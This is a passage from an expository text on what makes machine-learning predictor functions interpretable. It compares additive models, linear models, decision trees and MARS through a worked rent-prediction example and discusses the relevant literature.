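A single prediction still requires every component. For the usual flat of 60 square metres at 4 kilometres, the reader has to add 860, 0 and −40 to get 820 euros. With twelve inputs, they would have to read twelve curves and add twelve numbers to the constant. Working out the effect of changing one input is much easier, because the other components cancel and the reader needs only that input's curve.

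When the model predicts a probability, a reader needs all the components even to work out how much a change in one input changes the prediction. The components then usually sum to log-odds, so the effect of a step on the probability depends on the total before the step. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) works through an invented case with two inputs and one term for their interaction. The three contributions, read correctly from the plots, are −0.36, 0.13 and 0.25. The paper gives their sum as −0.02 and the probability as 49.5 per cent. The correct sum is +0.02, which makes the probability 50.5 per cent, so the addition error put the prediction on the wrong side of one half.

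### Fitting the components in turn

The classic way to fit an additive model is backfitting. It starts with provisional components, often zero everywhere, and fits the first one to whatever the others leave unexplained. It then does the same for each of the other components in turn, and repeats the cycle until the components hardly change.

An example with four flats shows why one cycle is not enough. A small flat near the centre rents for 900 euros, a small flat further out for 700, and two large flats further out for 1,000 each. The small flats average 800 euros and the large ones 1,000, so the first fit puts the effect of size at 200 euros. This is too low because the location of the flat near the centre raises the average for small flats. The procedure next fits distance to the remaining differences, then refits size. The estimated effect of size rises to 267 euros in the second cycle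 and 289 in the third, and it approaches 300. With an effect of 300 euros for size and 200 for location, the model matches all four rents exactly.

Newer additive models build their components differently. *Explainable boosting machines* use small decision trees. They also go through the inputs in turn, but they add a small correction to each component instead of refitting it. Each resulting component is a step function, with one level for each bin of the input's values. *SeqMaestro* (2026) uses such models, without interaction terms, to score nucleotide sequences on ten features, so ten curves show the whole function.

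*Neural additive models* use a separate neural network for each input and train all the networks together. Each network may be as opaque as any other, but because it has only one input, its behaviour can be plotted on an ordinary graph. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) study how hard it is for a computer to answer exact questions about additive models with different kinds of component. When the inputs are continuous and the components are splines (smooth curves made of joined polynomials), a computer can efficiently check whether an input makes any difference. For neural or boosted-tree components, the same check is intractable in the worst case, under standard assumptions. These results concern computation, not human reading, but they suggest that an additive form guarantees less when its components have no simple form.

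Many recent models also include components for pairs of inputs, which a reader has to inspect as heatmaps. *dnamite* notes that these components can improve accuracy but risk making predictions harder to interpret.

### Smooth and jagged components

The same input can have a gentle curve in one additive model and a jagged line in another. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people to rate how much mental effort such plots required, on a scale from 1 to 9. The 144 plots came from three kinds of additive model trained on real datasets. The best predictor of the average rating was the number of kinks, meaning points where the curve turns from rising to falling or the reverse. On a logarithmic scale, this number explained 86.4 per cent of the variance:

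effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + kinks).

For one input, the three kinds of model produced curves with 4, 6 and 50 kinks, for which the formula predicts efforts of 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1. A staircase-shaped curve that only rises has no kinks by this definition, so repeated changes of direction seem to tire readers, rather than steps themselves.

Effort is only indirect evidence of grasp. A preliminary analysis by Kruschel and colleagues found that more people misread values on plots with higher predicted effort. But the participants were unusually good at reading graphs, because the study excluded the 26 of 83 recruits who missed any of five screening questions. They also saw each plot without labels or context and never had to combine several components.

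*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey by Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), concludes that additive models are highly interpretable when they have few components and all of them are smooth. However, *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) reports earlier findings that very smooth components miss sharp jumps in the data, which tree-based components capture. If rents jump at 80 square metres, a smooth component will be easier to read but less accurate.

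Using a simpler model often sacrifices little accuracy. *ParamBoost* (2026), which builds components from smoothly joined cubic curves, finds that a much simpler model often predicts as well as a more complex one, or better. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) fits spline components and pairwise terms without requiring any curve to only rise or only fall. On three of the four datasets whose curves it presents, the model explains between 92 and 98.5 per cent of the variance in new data. The paper offers the plotted curves as evidence that the model is interpretable, which is weaker evidence than readers correctly answering questions about the model.

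*Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as readers. Each received a trained model printed as text and answered questions about its predictions, its sensitivity to changes, and the inputs needed for a given output. Plain linear regression and an additive model called SmartAdditive both scored 69 per cent, while an explainable boosting machine scored 49. SmartAdditive prints a component as a single coefficient where a straight line fits it well, and as a short table elsewhere. When it prints a slightly curved component as a straight line, the reader grasps an approximation of the function. Models with long printouts scored lowest, including a spline-based model, so smooth components did not help when their description was long. Results may differ for people looking at plots.

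### Whether linear models are easy to grasp

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton denies that linear models are intrinsically interpretable. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is vague, but human capacity is so limited that a linear model with enough inputs will fail this test however the word is interpreted. A compact neural network could therefore be more transparent than a very large linear model.

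Suppose the rent predictor had 300 additional inputs, such as the age of the boiler and the width of the hall, and each could change the predicted rent by at most 3 euros. A reader could still say at once how a new boiler would change the prediction. But together these inputs could change it by 900 euros, more than the rent of a typical flat, and the reader would have no sense of their total effect because none of them would seem worth remembering.

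Räz accepts the point about many inputs but replies that it applies to every kind of model. If understanding comes in degrees, it can decline as inputs are added, and a linear model can still be easier to grasp than a more complicated one with the same inputs.

Developers can also make the model sparse, so that it depends on few inputs. The lasso, a common method, adds a penalty of λ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) to the loss during training. The larger λ is, the more weights end up at exactly zero. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, propose the number of non-zero weights as one measure of a linear model's complexity. A reader can ignore any input whose weight is zero without error, but ignoring 300 inputs with small non-zero weights can produce errors that add up to 900 euros. The function itself therefore has to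 be sparse, and a sparse model may predict less accurately than the full one.

Another objection to reading weights as effects is that a weight depends on the unit its input is measured in. *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido, 2023) gives the example of a cancer model with a weight of 0.3 for a tumour's size in square millimetres and 0.5 for its percentage growth. Growth appears to matter more. If the doctor measures size in square centimetres, its weight becomes 30 and size appears to matter more, though the predictions stay the same. Similarly, the weight of distance in the rent formula is −50 per kilometre or −0.05 per metre. This is a good reason not to rank inputs by their weights, but a reader who keeps track of the units still gets the same answers to what-if questions.

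Correlated inputs make weights harder to interpret. Suppose the records give every flat's area twice, once from the landlord and once from the land registry, and the two entries always agree. Weights of 12 and 0, 6 and 6, or 20 and −8 on these entries then give identical predictions for every flat in the records. The −8 correctly describes the function, since raising only the registry's figure would lower the prediction, but it isn't evidence that more space lowers rents. Because the two figures never differ in practice, a reader who wants to anticipate real predictions has to add the two weights.

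Additive models have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues generated data in which the output depended directly on three inputs, then replaced one of them with a related input. Neural additive models trained on the original and the altered inputs had typical errors of 0.528 and 0.539, but a reader would draw different conclusions about the data from their components.

Weights can also change with the choice of inputs. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship more curved, a linear model began to put weight on irrelevant inputs.

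Räz replies that such cases concern understanding the world with the model. The linear model in the simulation does use the irrelevant inputs, so a person who reads this off its weights has understood the model correctly. The same reply applies to much of what Huber and colleagues argue. They ask whether a doctor would operate based on a weighted sum of size, shape and growth, and they hold that interpretability should convince users that a model is good enough to use. But a doctor may refuse to rely on the sum because she grasps it perfectly.

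The reply works less well for engineered inputs, which developers calculate from the raw data to make a linear model more accurate. Lipton points out that the parts of a model have an intuitive meaning only if its inputs do. Räz treats this too as a matter of understanding with the model, but it can also affect the grasp of the function itself. Suppose a developer defines z = a/(d + 1) and trains the predictor f = 340 + 40z. This function is linear in z, has a single weight and gives the usual flat a rent of 820 euros. But a client can change z only by changing the area or the distance. Adding 10 square metres raises the rent by 80 euros at 4 kilometres and by 400 euros in the centre, because the function is neither linear nor additive in area and distance.

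## Grasping through the form of the partition: decision trees

To grasp a function like the four-cell rent predictor, a person has to understand its partition, the division of all possible inputs into regions that do not overlap, because there are no weights to read or component functions to plot. Decision trees represent partitions as a series of yes-or-no questions, and they have a reputation for being easy to understand. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) quotes the statistician Leo Breiman, who gave trees "an A+" for interpretability, and argues that the grade is too generous.

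### How CART builds a tree

The most popular procedure for learning decision trees, according to Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, is CART, which Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. The name stands for classification and regression trees. For a numerical output such as rent, the procedure has four steps:

1. Try every possible split. For each input and each recorded value t, divide the records into those up to t and those above it, and predict the average output on each side. Keep the split with the smallest total squared error.
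2. Treat each of the two resulting regions as a new dataset and split it in the same way.
3. Stop when the tree reaches a preset size.
4. Prune the tree by undoing splits that improve accuracy too little to justify the extra region.

Suppose that the agency has records of eight flats:

| Flat | Area | Distance | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | 1 km | 800 |
| B | 60 m² | 2 km | 1,200 |
| C | 50 m² | 2.5 km | 800 |
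| D | 75 m² | 3 km | 1,200 |
| E | 65 m² | 4 km | 700 |
| F | 90 m² | 5 km | 1,000 |
| G | 80 m² | 6 km | 700 |
| H | 100 m² | 8 km | 1,000 |

Without any split, the best single prediction is the average rent, 925 euros, and the sum of squared errors is 295,000. There are seven possible splits on area and seven on distance. The best is at 3 kilometres, which reduces the sum to 250,000, slightly less than the 253,333 left by a split at 50 square metres. CART then splits the four nearer flats at 50 square metres and the four further ones at 80. All flats in the same region now have the same rent, so the error is zero, and the result is the four-cell predictor.

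How much CART prunes depends on the penalty the developer sets for each region. If the penalty is 95,000 per region, merging the two further regions into one with a rent of 850 euros reduces the total penalty by 95,000 and adds only 90,000 to the error, so CART would merge them. With a penalty of 80,000 per region, it would keep all four regions.

Räz writes the resulting predictor function as a sum of constants over regions:

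f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ · I(x ∈ Rᵢ).

Here Rᵢ is a region, cᵢ is the average output of the records in it, and I equals 1 if x lies in Rᵢ and 0 otherwise. Since every x lies in exactly one region, all terms but one are zero. For the usual flat of 60 square metres at 4 kilometres, the sum is 0 + 0 + 700 + 0.

### Reading the tree from the top down

The formula leaves the regions to be described separately, and the tree diagram supplies the description:

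```
Is the flat more than 3 km from the centre?
├── No:  Is it larger than 50 m²?
│        ├── No:    800 euros
│        └── Yes: 1,200 euros
└── Yes: Is it larger than 80 m²?
         ├── No:    700 euros
         └── Yes: 1,000 euros
```

Each question is a node, and each rent at the end of a path is a leaf. For the usual flat, the answers are yes and no, which lead to 700 euros. If the same flat were 2 kilometres out, the first answer would be no. The question about area would then be whether the flat is larger than 50 square metres. It is, so the rent would be 1,200 euros. If the flat were 70 square metres but in its original location, neither the answers nor the rent would change.

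Räz holds that people grasp a decision tree from the top down, understanding first the partition and then the value in each region, whereas they can grasp a linear function from the bottom up, starting from its behaviour at one point.

A reader who wants a single prediction can follow one path and ignore most of the partition. For general properties, the top-down order of the questions matters, because it makes some properties easier to check than others. To check that extra space never lowers the rent, the reader compares the two leaves under each question about area, 800 with 1,200 and 700 with 1,000. Checking that extra distance never raises the rent takes more care, because the first question is about distance and the leaves to compare are on different branches. The reader has to compare each pair of leaves that some flat could move between without changing size. These pairs are 800 and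 700, 1,200 and 700, and 1,200 and 1,000. The leaves for 800 and 1,000 are not a pair, because no flat is both at most 50 and more than 80 square metres.

### Why simple regions are not enough

Every region of a CART tree is a rectangle, or the higher-dimensional equivalent. Räz follows a standard textbook in attributing the clarity of trees to how CART makes these rectangles, which is by cutting one region in two at every step. Having rectangular regions is not enough to make a partition easy to describe, because rectangles can fit together in complicated ways.

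Some partitions into rectangles can't be made like this. The smallest example has five rectangles arranged like a pinwheel, with four arms around a centre. On the map of flats it could look like this, with each letter standing for a region with its own rent:

| | Up to 50 m² | 50 to 80 m² | Above 80 m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 6 km | S | R | R |
| 3 to 6 km | S | T | Q |
| Up to 3 km | P | P | Q |

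The first question in a tree cuts straight across the whole map. A cut at 50 square metres divides region P, one at 80 square metres divides R, one at 3 kilometres divides Q, and one at 6 kilometres divides S. Any other cut also divides at least one region. A tree can still compute this function, but it needs at least six leaves. If the first cut is at 50 square metres, for instance, P's rent appears on two leaves in different branches, and the reader has to notice that both leaves describe the same region.

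*Combinatorics of rectangulations* (2024) states that, in two dimensions, successive full cuts can produce a division into rectangles if and only if the division contains no pinwheel. *From geometry to generating functions* (2024) describes nested pinwheels, in which one pinwheel lies inside the central rectangle of another. A tree would have to split regions of the inner pinwheel as well as the outer one.

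The pinwheel is easy to grasp at a glance from its map, and five rules describe it completely, such as "up to 80 square metres and up to 3 kilometres: P". Only the centre needs four conditions. But a reader given just the rules would have to check that they never conflict and that they cover every flat. A tree needs no such check, because every answer sends a flat down exactly one branch. This matters little for five rules about two inputs, but a lot for forty rules about twelve inputs, where no map is available.

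### A picture that works for many inputs

Nobody can draw the full graph of a function with twelve inputs, but a tree diagram of the same function fits on a page because each node tests only one input, however many there are. A tree with three questions uses at most three of the twelve inputs, so the reader can safely ignore the rest, just as they can ignore inputs with zero weight in a sparse linear model.

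People can use a small tree from memory. Bau's example is START, a tree for sorting casualties by urgency, which is simple enough for emergency crews to memorise and apply in seconds.

The tree diagram doesn't show everything that a graph does. The rent map shows which of its four regions are large and which ones touch. In the tree, every leaf takes up the same space, whether it covers half of all possible flats or only a few, and two regions that share a border can be at opposite ends of the page.

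The depth D of a tree is the number of questions on its longest path. It limits how much a person has to inspect, but the limit for a single prediction is very different from the limit for the whole function:

| Depth | Questions for one prediction, at most | Leaves in the whole tree, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 6 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 |
| D | D | 2 to the power D |

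Real trees often have fewer leaves than this, but not always. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, trained trees with a maximum depth of six on many public datasets. On the "letter" dataset, the tree had all 64 possible leaves but classified only 58 per cent of the test cases correctly. On another dataset, a tree with one question and two leaves was right 90 per cent of the time. Someone could follow any path through the 64-leaf tree in a few seconds and still have little idea how it treats inputs in general.

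### Trees that are too large

Without early stopping or pruning, CART can fit any finite dataset perfectly, provided that no two records have the same inputs but different outputs. A tree can therefore match an arbitrarily complicated function at every recorded point. Räz concludes that trees are not intrinsically interpretable and that only small ones deserve their reputation for interpretability.

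A perfect fit is a problem only when it requires too many leaves. The tree for the eight flats fits every record with four. An exact tree for the linear rent predictor, f(a, d) = 300 + 12a − 50d, needs one leaf for each of the 13,231 combinations, because neighbouring flats on the agency's form always have different rents. If each question divides the remaining values about in half, 15 questions are enough to reach any leaf. But like the table-holder, a person who uses this tree can find every rent without knowing the rule behind them.

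### The order of the questions

The partition doesn't determine the tree. If the area threshold were 50 square metres at every distance, the four cells would meet in a cross, and a tree could start with either question and end with the same cells. The actual four-cell predictor also has a tree that starts with area:

```
Is the flat larger than 50 m²?
├── No:  Is it more than 3 km from the centre?
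│        ├── No:    800 euros
│        └── Yes:   700 euros
└── Yes: Is it more than 3 km from the centre?
         ├── No:  1,200 euros
         └── Yes: Is it larger than 80 m²?
                  ├── No:    700 euros
                  └── Yes: 1,000 euros
```

This tree has five leaves, because the first question cuts the 700-euro region in two. It gives the same rent as the original tree for every flat, but it shows more clearly that the rent of small flats drops by 100 euros beyond 3 kilometres.

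McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, measured how common such duplicates are. They collected all the trees whose accuracy and size, taken together, were close to the best possible on a dataset, and then counted how many different functions these trees computed. The averages were:

| Dataset | Trees | Different functions |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrest after prison (COMPAS) | 12,785 | 2,135 |
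| Acceptance of coupons | 666 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 4,657 |

Some of the duplicates had trivial redundancies. McTavish and colleagues removed these, but many duplicates remained. In the COMPAS data, for example, 3,913 trees were left, still nearly twice the number of functions.

Readers can easily mistake the order of the questions for a property of the function. In the simplest example from McTavish and colleagues, the output is 1 only if two yes-or-no inputs are both 1, so the inputs play identical roles. A tree has to start with one of them, and a common measure of importance, based on how well each split separates the outcomes, then ranks the two differently. The order also matters when a record is incomplete. If the first input is missing and the second is 0, the output must be 0, but someone following a tree that starts with the first input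 cannot get past the first question.

McTavish and colleagues propose replacing the tree with a shortest list of sufficient conditions for each outcome, whose order doesn't matter. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, show that computing this list can take exponential time for some trees. The method can also wrongly report that two equivalent trees differ, unless the program makes the same choices on every run. They prove that a computer can compare two trees in polynomial time without the list. One simple way is to check whether any input reaches both a leaf in one tree and a leaf with a different prediction in the other. If none does, the trees are equivalent. Two trees with 64 leaves each need at most 4,096 of these checks, which a computer can do quickly but are too many for a person to do by hand. Someone could know both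 diagrams well and not realise that they represent the same function.

The different trees discussed so far all represent the same function, but retraining on changed data can produce a different function. If flat B had rented for 1,140 euros instead of 1,200, CART would have split on area first, at 50 square metres, and predicted 800 euros for every smaller flat, however far out. Räz acknowledges this sensitivity to the data but places it outside functional interpretability.

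### Conditions that make no difference

The area-first tree has a path for flats that are larger than 50 square metres, more than 3 kilometres out and no larger than 80 square metres. Their rent is 700 euros, but the first condition doesn't affect it, because smaller flats at that distance also cost 700. A reader who took the whole path as the explanation of the rent would include a condition that doesn't matter.

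The 2020 paper by Izza and colleagues gives an example from a textbook dataset about whether the weather suits tennis. One path in a tree trained on it requires high humidity and an overcast sky, but the overcast sky alone is sufficient for the prediction. Their 2022 paper examines a published tree for classifying positions in noughts and crosses. One of its paths has conditions on five squares, but if the two right-hand corners both contain an x, the prediction is the same for all eight combinations of the other three conditions.

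For some functions, every tree has a path with unneeded conditions. Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of m yes-or-no inputs is 1. Whichever input the tree asks about first, a "yes" settles the output, and a "no" leaves the same kind of function with one fewer input. The tree therefore has a path with m − 1 answers of "no" followed by a "yes", although the last condition alone guarantees the output 1. With twenty inputs, this path is twenty times as long as the shortest explanation.

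Izza and colleagues found irrelevant inputs on 55 to 75 per cent of the paths in published trees built by algorithms that search for small, accurate trees. In the trees they trained themselves, the share varied widely, reaching 86 per cent on a dataset about cars. They conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations.

That condition limits the conclusion, because Izza and colleagues assess explanations of single predictions, whereas functional interpretability concerns the whole function. A tree can give good explanations of single predictions and still be hard to grasp as a whole. The 64-leaf tree had irrelevant inputs on only 1 per cent of its paths, yet it is much harder to grasp than the function that gives 1 if any input is 1, which can be stated in half a sentence. Still, irrelevant conditions harm people's what-if inferences.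 Someone who sees only the path for high humidity and an overcast sky may well conclude that lower humidity would change the prediction. A reader with the whole tree can check the other branch, though in a deep tree this may mean checking many leaves.

An algorithm can remove the irrelevant conditions quickly. For each input on a path, it lets that input take any value and checks whether a leaf with a different prediction becomes reachable. If none does, it drops the input from the explanation. But the shortened explanations can overlap, so they no longer divide the input space into separate regions as the tree does.

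Paths are a better guide to what would change a prediction. Izza and colleagues show that each minimal set of inputs whose change could alter the prediction corresponds to a path with a different prediction, so a reader can find all these sets by checking the other leaves. For the usual flat at 700 euros, reaching the 1,200 leaf requires changing the distance, and reaching the 1,000 leaf requires changing the area. Reaching the 800 leaf requires changing both, so that set is not minimal.

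### Trees with plots inside them

An ordinary node compares an input with one threshold, so a tree needs several nodes to represent an effect that goes up and down. Suppose that the expensive parts of a city are those within 1 kilometre of the centre and those between 4 and 6 kilometres from it. In these zones a flat rents for 800 euros if it is no larger than 50 square metres and 1,200 if it is larger. Elsewhere it rents for 700 euros up to 80 square metres and 1,000 above that. A tree with ordinary nodes needs three nodes to divide the distances into four intervals, and then one node for area in each interval. It therefore has seven of these nodes and eight leaves, although the rule has only four different rents.

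Upadhya and Cohen (2025) propose shape generalised trees in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*. Each node holds a function of one input, shown to the reader as a small plot, that can send several separate ranges of values down the same branch. For the city with the ring, a single node could send the two expensive zones one way and all other distances the other way. Adding one split on area to each branch gives a tree with three nodes and four leaves.

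To learn such a node, the procedure uses a small internal CART tree to divide one input's values into bins, then assigns the bins to branches so that the cases on each branch have outcomes as similar as possible. Upadhya and Cohen prove that a shape generalised tree can represent any ordinary tree's function with the same number of nodes. They also prove that an ordinary tree can need arbitrarily many more nodes than a shape generalised tree for the same function. If the output alternates from one interval of an input to the next, an ordinary tree needs more nodes for every additional interval, while a shape generalised tree needs a fixed number.

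The gains in accuracy were modest. Across 26 datasets, shape generalised trees of depth six classified 86.2 per cent of test cases correctly on average, compared with 85.1 per cent for CART. A newer method that searches more thoroughly for ordinary trees also reached 86.2 per cent. Allowing three branches at each node raised the average for shape generalised trees to 87.8 per cent.

Counting nodes makes these trees look simpler than they are, because some of the complexity has moved into the plots. Upadhya and Cohen (2026), in *Literati*, take this into account with an algorithm that searches for the tree that minimises

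errors + Σ (λ + α · K).

The sum runs over the nodes, and K is the number of change-points in a node's function, where the branch switches. An ordinary threshold has K = 1. The developer sets the penalty λ for each node and the penalty α for each change-point, and can also cap K so that each plot stays readable. For the city with the ring, the ordinary tree has seven nodes and seven change-points, while the shape generalised tree has three nodes and five change-points. The improvement is therefore large if nodes make a tree hard to grasp, and smaller if change-points do. On 24 datasets, this algorithm's trees were more accurate on both training and test data than those from the other tree methods compared.

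Neither result shows which kind of tree people grasp more easily. Upadhya and Cohen (2025) concede that a plotted function can take more effort to interpret than a threshold, and they leave studies with human readers to future work.

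## Whether there is one kind of grasp or several

People can grasp both of the original rent predictors, but they read a formula to grasp the linear one and a tree to grasp the one with four cells. It would be natural to suppose that some common feature makes both functions easy, and that interpretability is the degree to which a function has this feature. Räz argues against this, roughly as follows:

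1. Linear models and small decision trees are both highly interpretable.
2. If interpretability were a single property, the same feature should make both of them interpretable.
3. No mathematical property of the functions can be that feature. Linear functions are continuous, smooth and monotone, but small trees in general are none of these, and they are not linear either.
4. People also grasp the two differently, linear functions through the form of the function and trees through the form of the partition.

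Therefore interpretability is not a single property, even in the narrow sense that concerns only the predictor function.

The four-cell predictor illustrates most of this, since its predicted rents jump at the cell boundaries. It happens to be monotone, but a tree that predicted lower rents for the largest flats than for medium-sized ones would not be. The only functions in both families are the constant ones. A tree with no questions represents the same kind of function as a linear formula whose weights are all zero. Räz calls these functions maximally interpretable. Someone who knows that a predictor gives 925 euros for every flat knows the whole function.

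### What the two functions might share

Lipton's doubts about linear models, which he extends to trees, concern very large models. They don't undermine Räz's argument, which requires only that small linear models and small trees be easy to grasp.

The claim that they share no suitable mathematical property is more open to doubt, because Räz checks only a few properties. For example, both rent predictors are piecewise linear with few pieces. The linear predictor has one sloping piece, and the other has four flat ones. A large neural network of the kind described earlier can have an enormous number of pieces.

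Counting pieces is not enough, however. A linear function of 302 inputs has only one piece, and a function with four regions and a separate linear formula in each has only four, but the reader of the second function has to master a partition and four formulas. Friedman (1990), in *Multivariate Adaptive Regression Splines*, reports that statisticians had proposed trees of this kind but few people used them. An ordinary tree tends to use only the inputs that matter in each region. Trees with linear formulas mostly lose this advantage, and Friedman thinks this limits both their power and their interpretability. A measure based on pieces would therefore also have to account for how complicated the regions and the formulas are, two things that Räz wants to keep separate.

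Another candidate is a short description, though some short rules are very hard to grasp. Three numbers fix the linear predictor, and three thresholds and four rents fix the other. But hardly anyone could anticipate the rents set by this one-line rule: add the area to ten times the distance, square the result, and charge the last three digits in euros. At 4 kilometres, a flat of 64 square metres would cost 816 euros and one of 65 would cost 25.

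### A model that combines the two

The best candidate for a union of linear models and trees is multivariate adaptive regression splines, or MARS, which Friedman developed as a generalisation of tree-growing. He starts from a tree written as a sum over its regions, and splits each region's indicator into one bracket per condition. The four-cell predictor is then

f(a, d) = 800·[d ≤ 3][a ≤ 50] + 1,200·[d ≤ 3][a > 50] + 700·[d > 3][a ≤ 80] + 1,000·[d > 3][a > 80].

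Each split replaces one term with two longer products, so the terms tend to involve more inputs as the tree grows. Friedman concludes that this procedure cannot produce an additive model of more than one input. The rents in the leaves might happen to fit an additive pattern, but he notes that a reader could not tell this from the form of the tree.

MARS changes the procedure in three ways:

- It replaces the brackets with hinge functions. The hinge (x − t)₊ is zero up to the knot t and then rises in a straight line, and its mirror image (t − x)₊ falls to zero at t and stays there. The output therefore bends at a knot, where a tree's output would jump.
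- It keeps the old term when it adds the two new ones, so short terms survive alongside long ones.
- It allows each input only once in any product.

MARS grows a model from a constant. At each step it tries multiplying every existing term by every available pair of hinges, with knots at the recorded values, and adds the pair of products that reduces the error most. It stops at a preset number of terms, when the model usually fits the records too closely. Pruning then removes terms one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal worsens the fit least. Any term except the constant can be removed because the terms overlap. This would not work for a tree, where deleting one region's term would make the prediction zero throughout that region.

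Suppose that growing first adds (a − 50)₊ and (50 − a)₊, then multiplies (a − 50)₊ by (d − 3)₊ and by (3 − d)₊, and that pruning leaves two of these four terms:

f(a, d) = 740 + 10(a − 50)₊ − 2(a − 50)₊(d − 3)₊.

For the usual flat of 60 square metres at 4 kilometres, this gives 740 + 100 − 20 = 820 euros. Flats of up to 50 square metres cost 740 euros wherever they are. Above that size, an extra square metre adds 10 euros within 3 kilometres of the centre, 8 euros at 4 kilometres and nothing at 8 kilometres. At 10 kilometres it subtracts 4 euros.

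With only two terms, a reader can work this out directly. For longer models, Friedman regroups the terms by the inputs they contain:

f(x) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼₖ(xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ) + …

The first sum collects the terms with one input, the second collects those with two, and so on. Räz regards this regrouped form, which Friedman calls an ANOVA decomposition, as the main reason MARS is interpretable. It shows which inputs appear alone and which appear in combination, and a reader can plot the parts with one or two inputs. In the example, distance has no term of its own, so it affects the prediction only through its interaction with area.

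An input's own term can still mislead if the input also takes part in an interaction. The agency's form accepts no distances above 10 kilometres, and for those flats the same function can also take the form

f(a, d) = 740 − 4(a − 50)₊ + 2(a − 50)₊(10 − d)₊ − 2(a − 50)₊(3 − d)₊.

Area's own term changed from +10 to −4 because it now gives the effect of area 10 kilometres from the centre instead of near it. Reading either number as "the effect of area" would be wrong for most flats.

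The two original predictors also look very different when written in MARS form. On the agency's form, the linear predictor is 540 + 12(a − 20)₊ − 50(d − 0)₊, which has two hinge terms. The four-cell predictor is more awkward, because a jump of 300 euros at 80 square metres has to become a steep ramp, 300(a − 80)₊ − 300(a − 81)₊. Ramps can reproduce this predictor exactly, since the agency's form accepts only whole square metres and steps of 100 metres, but the obvious way takes twelve hinge terms. Few people would find these easier to read than a tree with three questions, so the number of terms is a poor guide to how hard the tree is to grasp.

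### Adding two kinds of simplicity

Pruning produces a series of ever smaller models, and the procedure has to choose one. SAS's *The ADAPTIVEREG Procedure*, a software manual, explains that the fit to the original records is not a suitable criterion, since the aim is good prediction. MARS instead uses generalised cross-validation. In a common textbook version, it picks the model with the lowest value of

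Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / (1 − M/N)², where M = r + cK.

Here N is the number of records, r the number of terms including the constant, K the number of knots, and c the number of terms each knot counts as.

Räz points out that simplicity in MARS is literally a sum of two kinds of simplicity. One is associated with linear models, which are simpler when they use fewer variables, and the other with trees, which are simpler when they have fewer splits. He finds no theoretical justification for any particular balance between the two and regards the choice as pragmatic.

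The penalty c for each knot can decide which of two models counts as simpler. A model with a constant and three single hinges, each at its own knot, has four terms and three knots. A model with a constant and two complete pairs of hinges has five terms and two knots. The first counts as simpler if c is less than 1, and the second if c is more than 1.

The choice of c can also change the predictor function. In the two-term example, r is 3 and K is 2, and without the product term they would be 2 and 1. With 50 records and c set to 3, M is 9 with the product and 5 without it, so the product is kept only if it reduces the squared error by at least 17 per cent. If c is 1, a reduction of about 8 per cent is enough. If the product reduces the error by 12 per cent, it is therefore kept when c is 1 and dropped when c is 3, and distance affects the predicted rent only when it is kept.

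Räz may overstate how arbitrary the balance is. Textbooks usually recommend a value of about 3 for c, based on mathematical results and simulations. But those results concern how well the model will predict new cases, so they aren't evidence that a reader finds one extra knot as hard as three extra terms. Experimenters could try to use people's answers to estimate how many extra terms are as hard as one extra knot, much as Virgolin and colleagues estimated weights for the symbols and operations in a formula. The number might well differ between readers and between questions.

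### Four dimensions without an overall score

Räz draws four dimensions of interpretability from his cases. A predictor function is generally harder to grasp when it has more inputs, when the model is larger, when single inputs have less linear effects, and when interactions are more complex or involve more inputs.

The number of inputs seems to matter mainly when it makes the model larger, since a reader can ignore any input that a small tree does not use.

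Interactions are harder to rank. Räz argues that a function can remain interpretable when its interactions go beyond pairs, even though people can plot an interaction between two inputs but not one between four. Even fairly small trees can contain interactions among many inputs and still be easy to grasp. Suppose a flat costs 1,500 euros if it is larger than 80 square metres, lies within 3 kilometres of the centre, has a balcony and has a new kitchen, and 800 euros otherwise. Each input affects the price only when the other three have the right values, yet the whole function fits into one sentence. Räz explains that such interactions are easy to grasp because they are of a very simple kind, a sequence of yes-or-no decisions.

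This tree is worse than some other predictors on one dimension and better on others:

| Predictor | Inputs | Size | Non-linearity | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with the 300 minor inputs | 302 | 303 numbers | None | None |
| Tree for the 1,500-euro flats | 4 | 5 leaves | One threshold per input | Among all four inputs |
| Additive, with two jagged curves | 2 | 2 curves | 50 kinks per curve | None |

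Each of the three is simpler than each of the others in at least one column, so ranking them would require deciding how many kinks are as bad as an interaction among four inputs. Developers face a similar choice between additive models, which rule out interactions but allow almost any curve, and MARS, which allows interactions but builds them from simple hinges.

Some comparisons can be made without weighting the four dimensions. Räz places deep neural networks at the unfavourable end of all four, since they usually have many inputs, a great many parameters, strong non-linearity and interactions among many inputs. He can therefore call them less interpretable than the linear rent predictor without an overall score for either.

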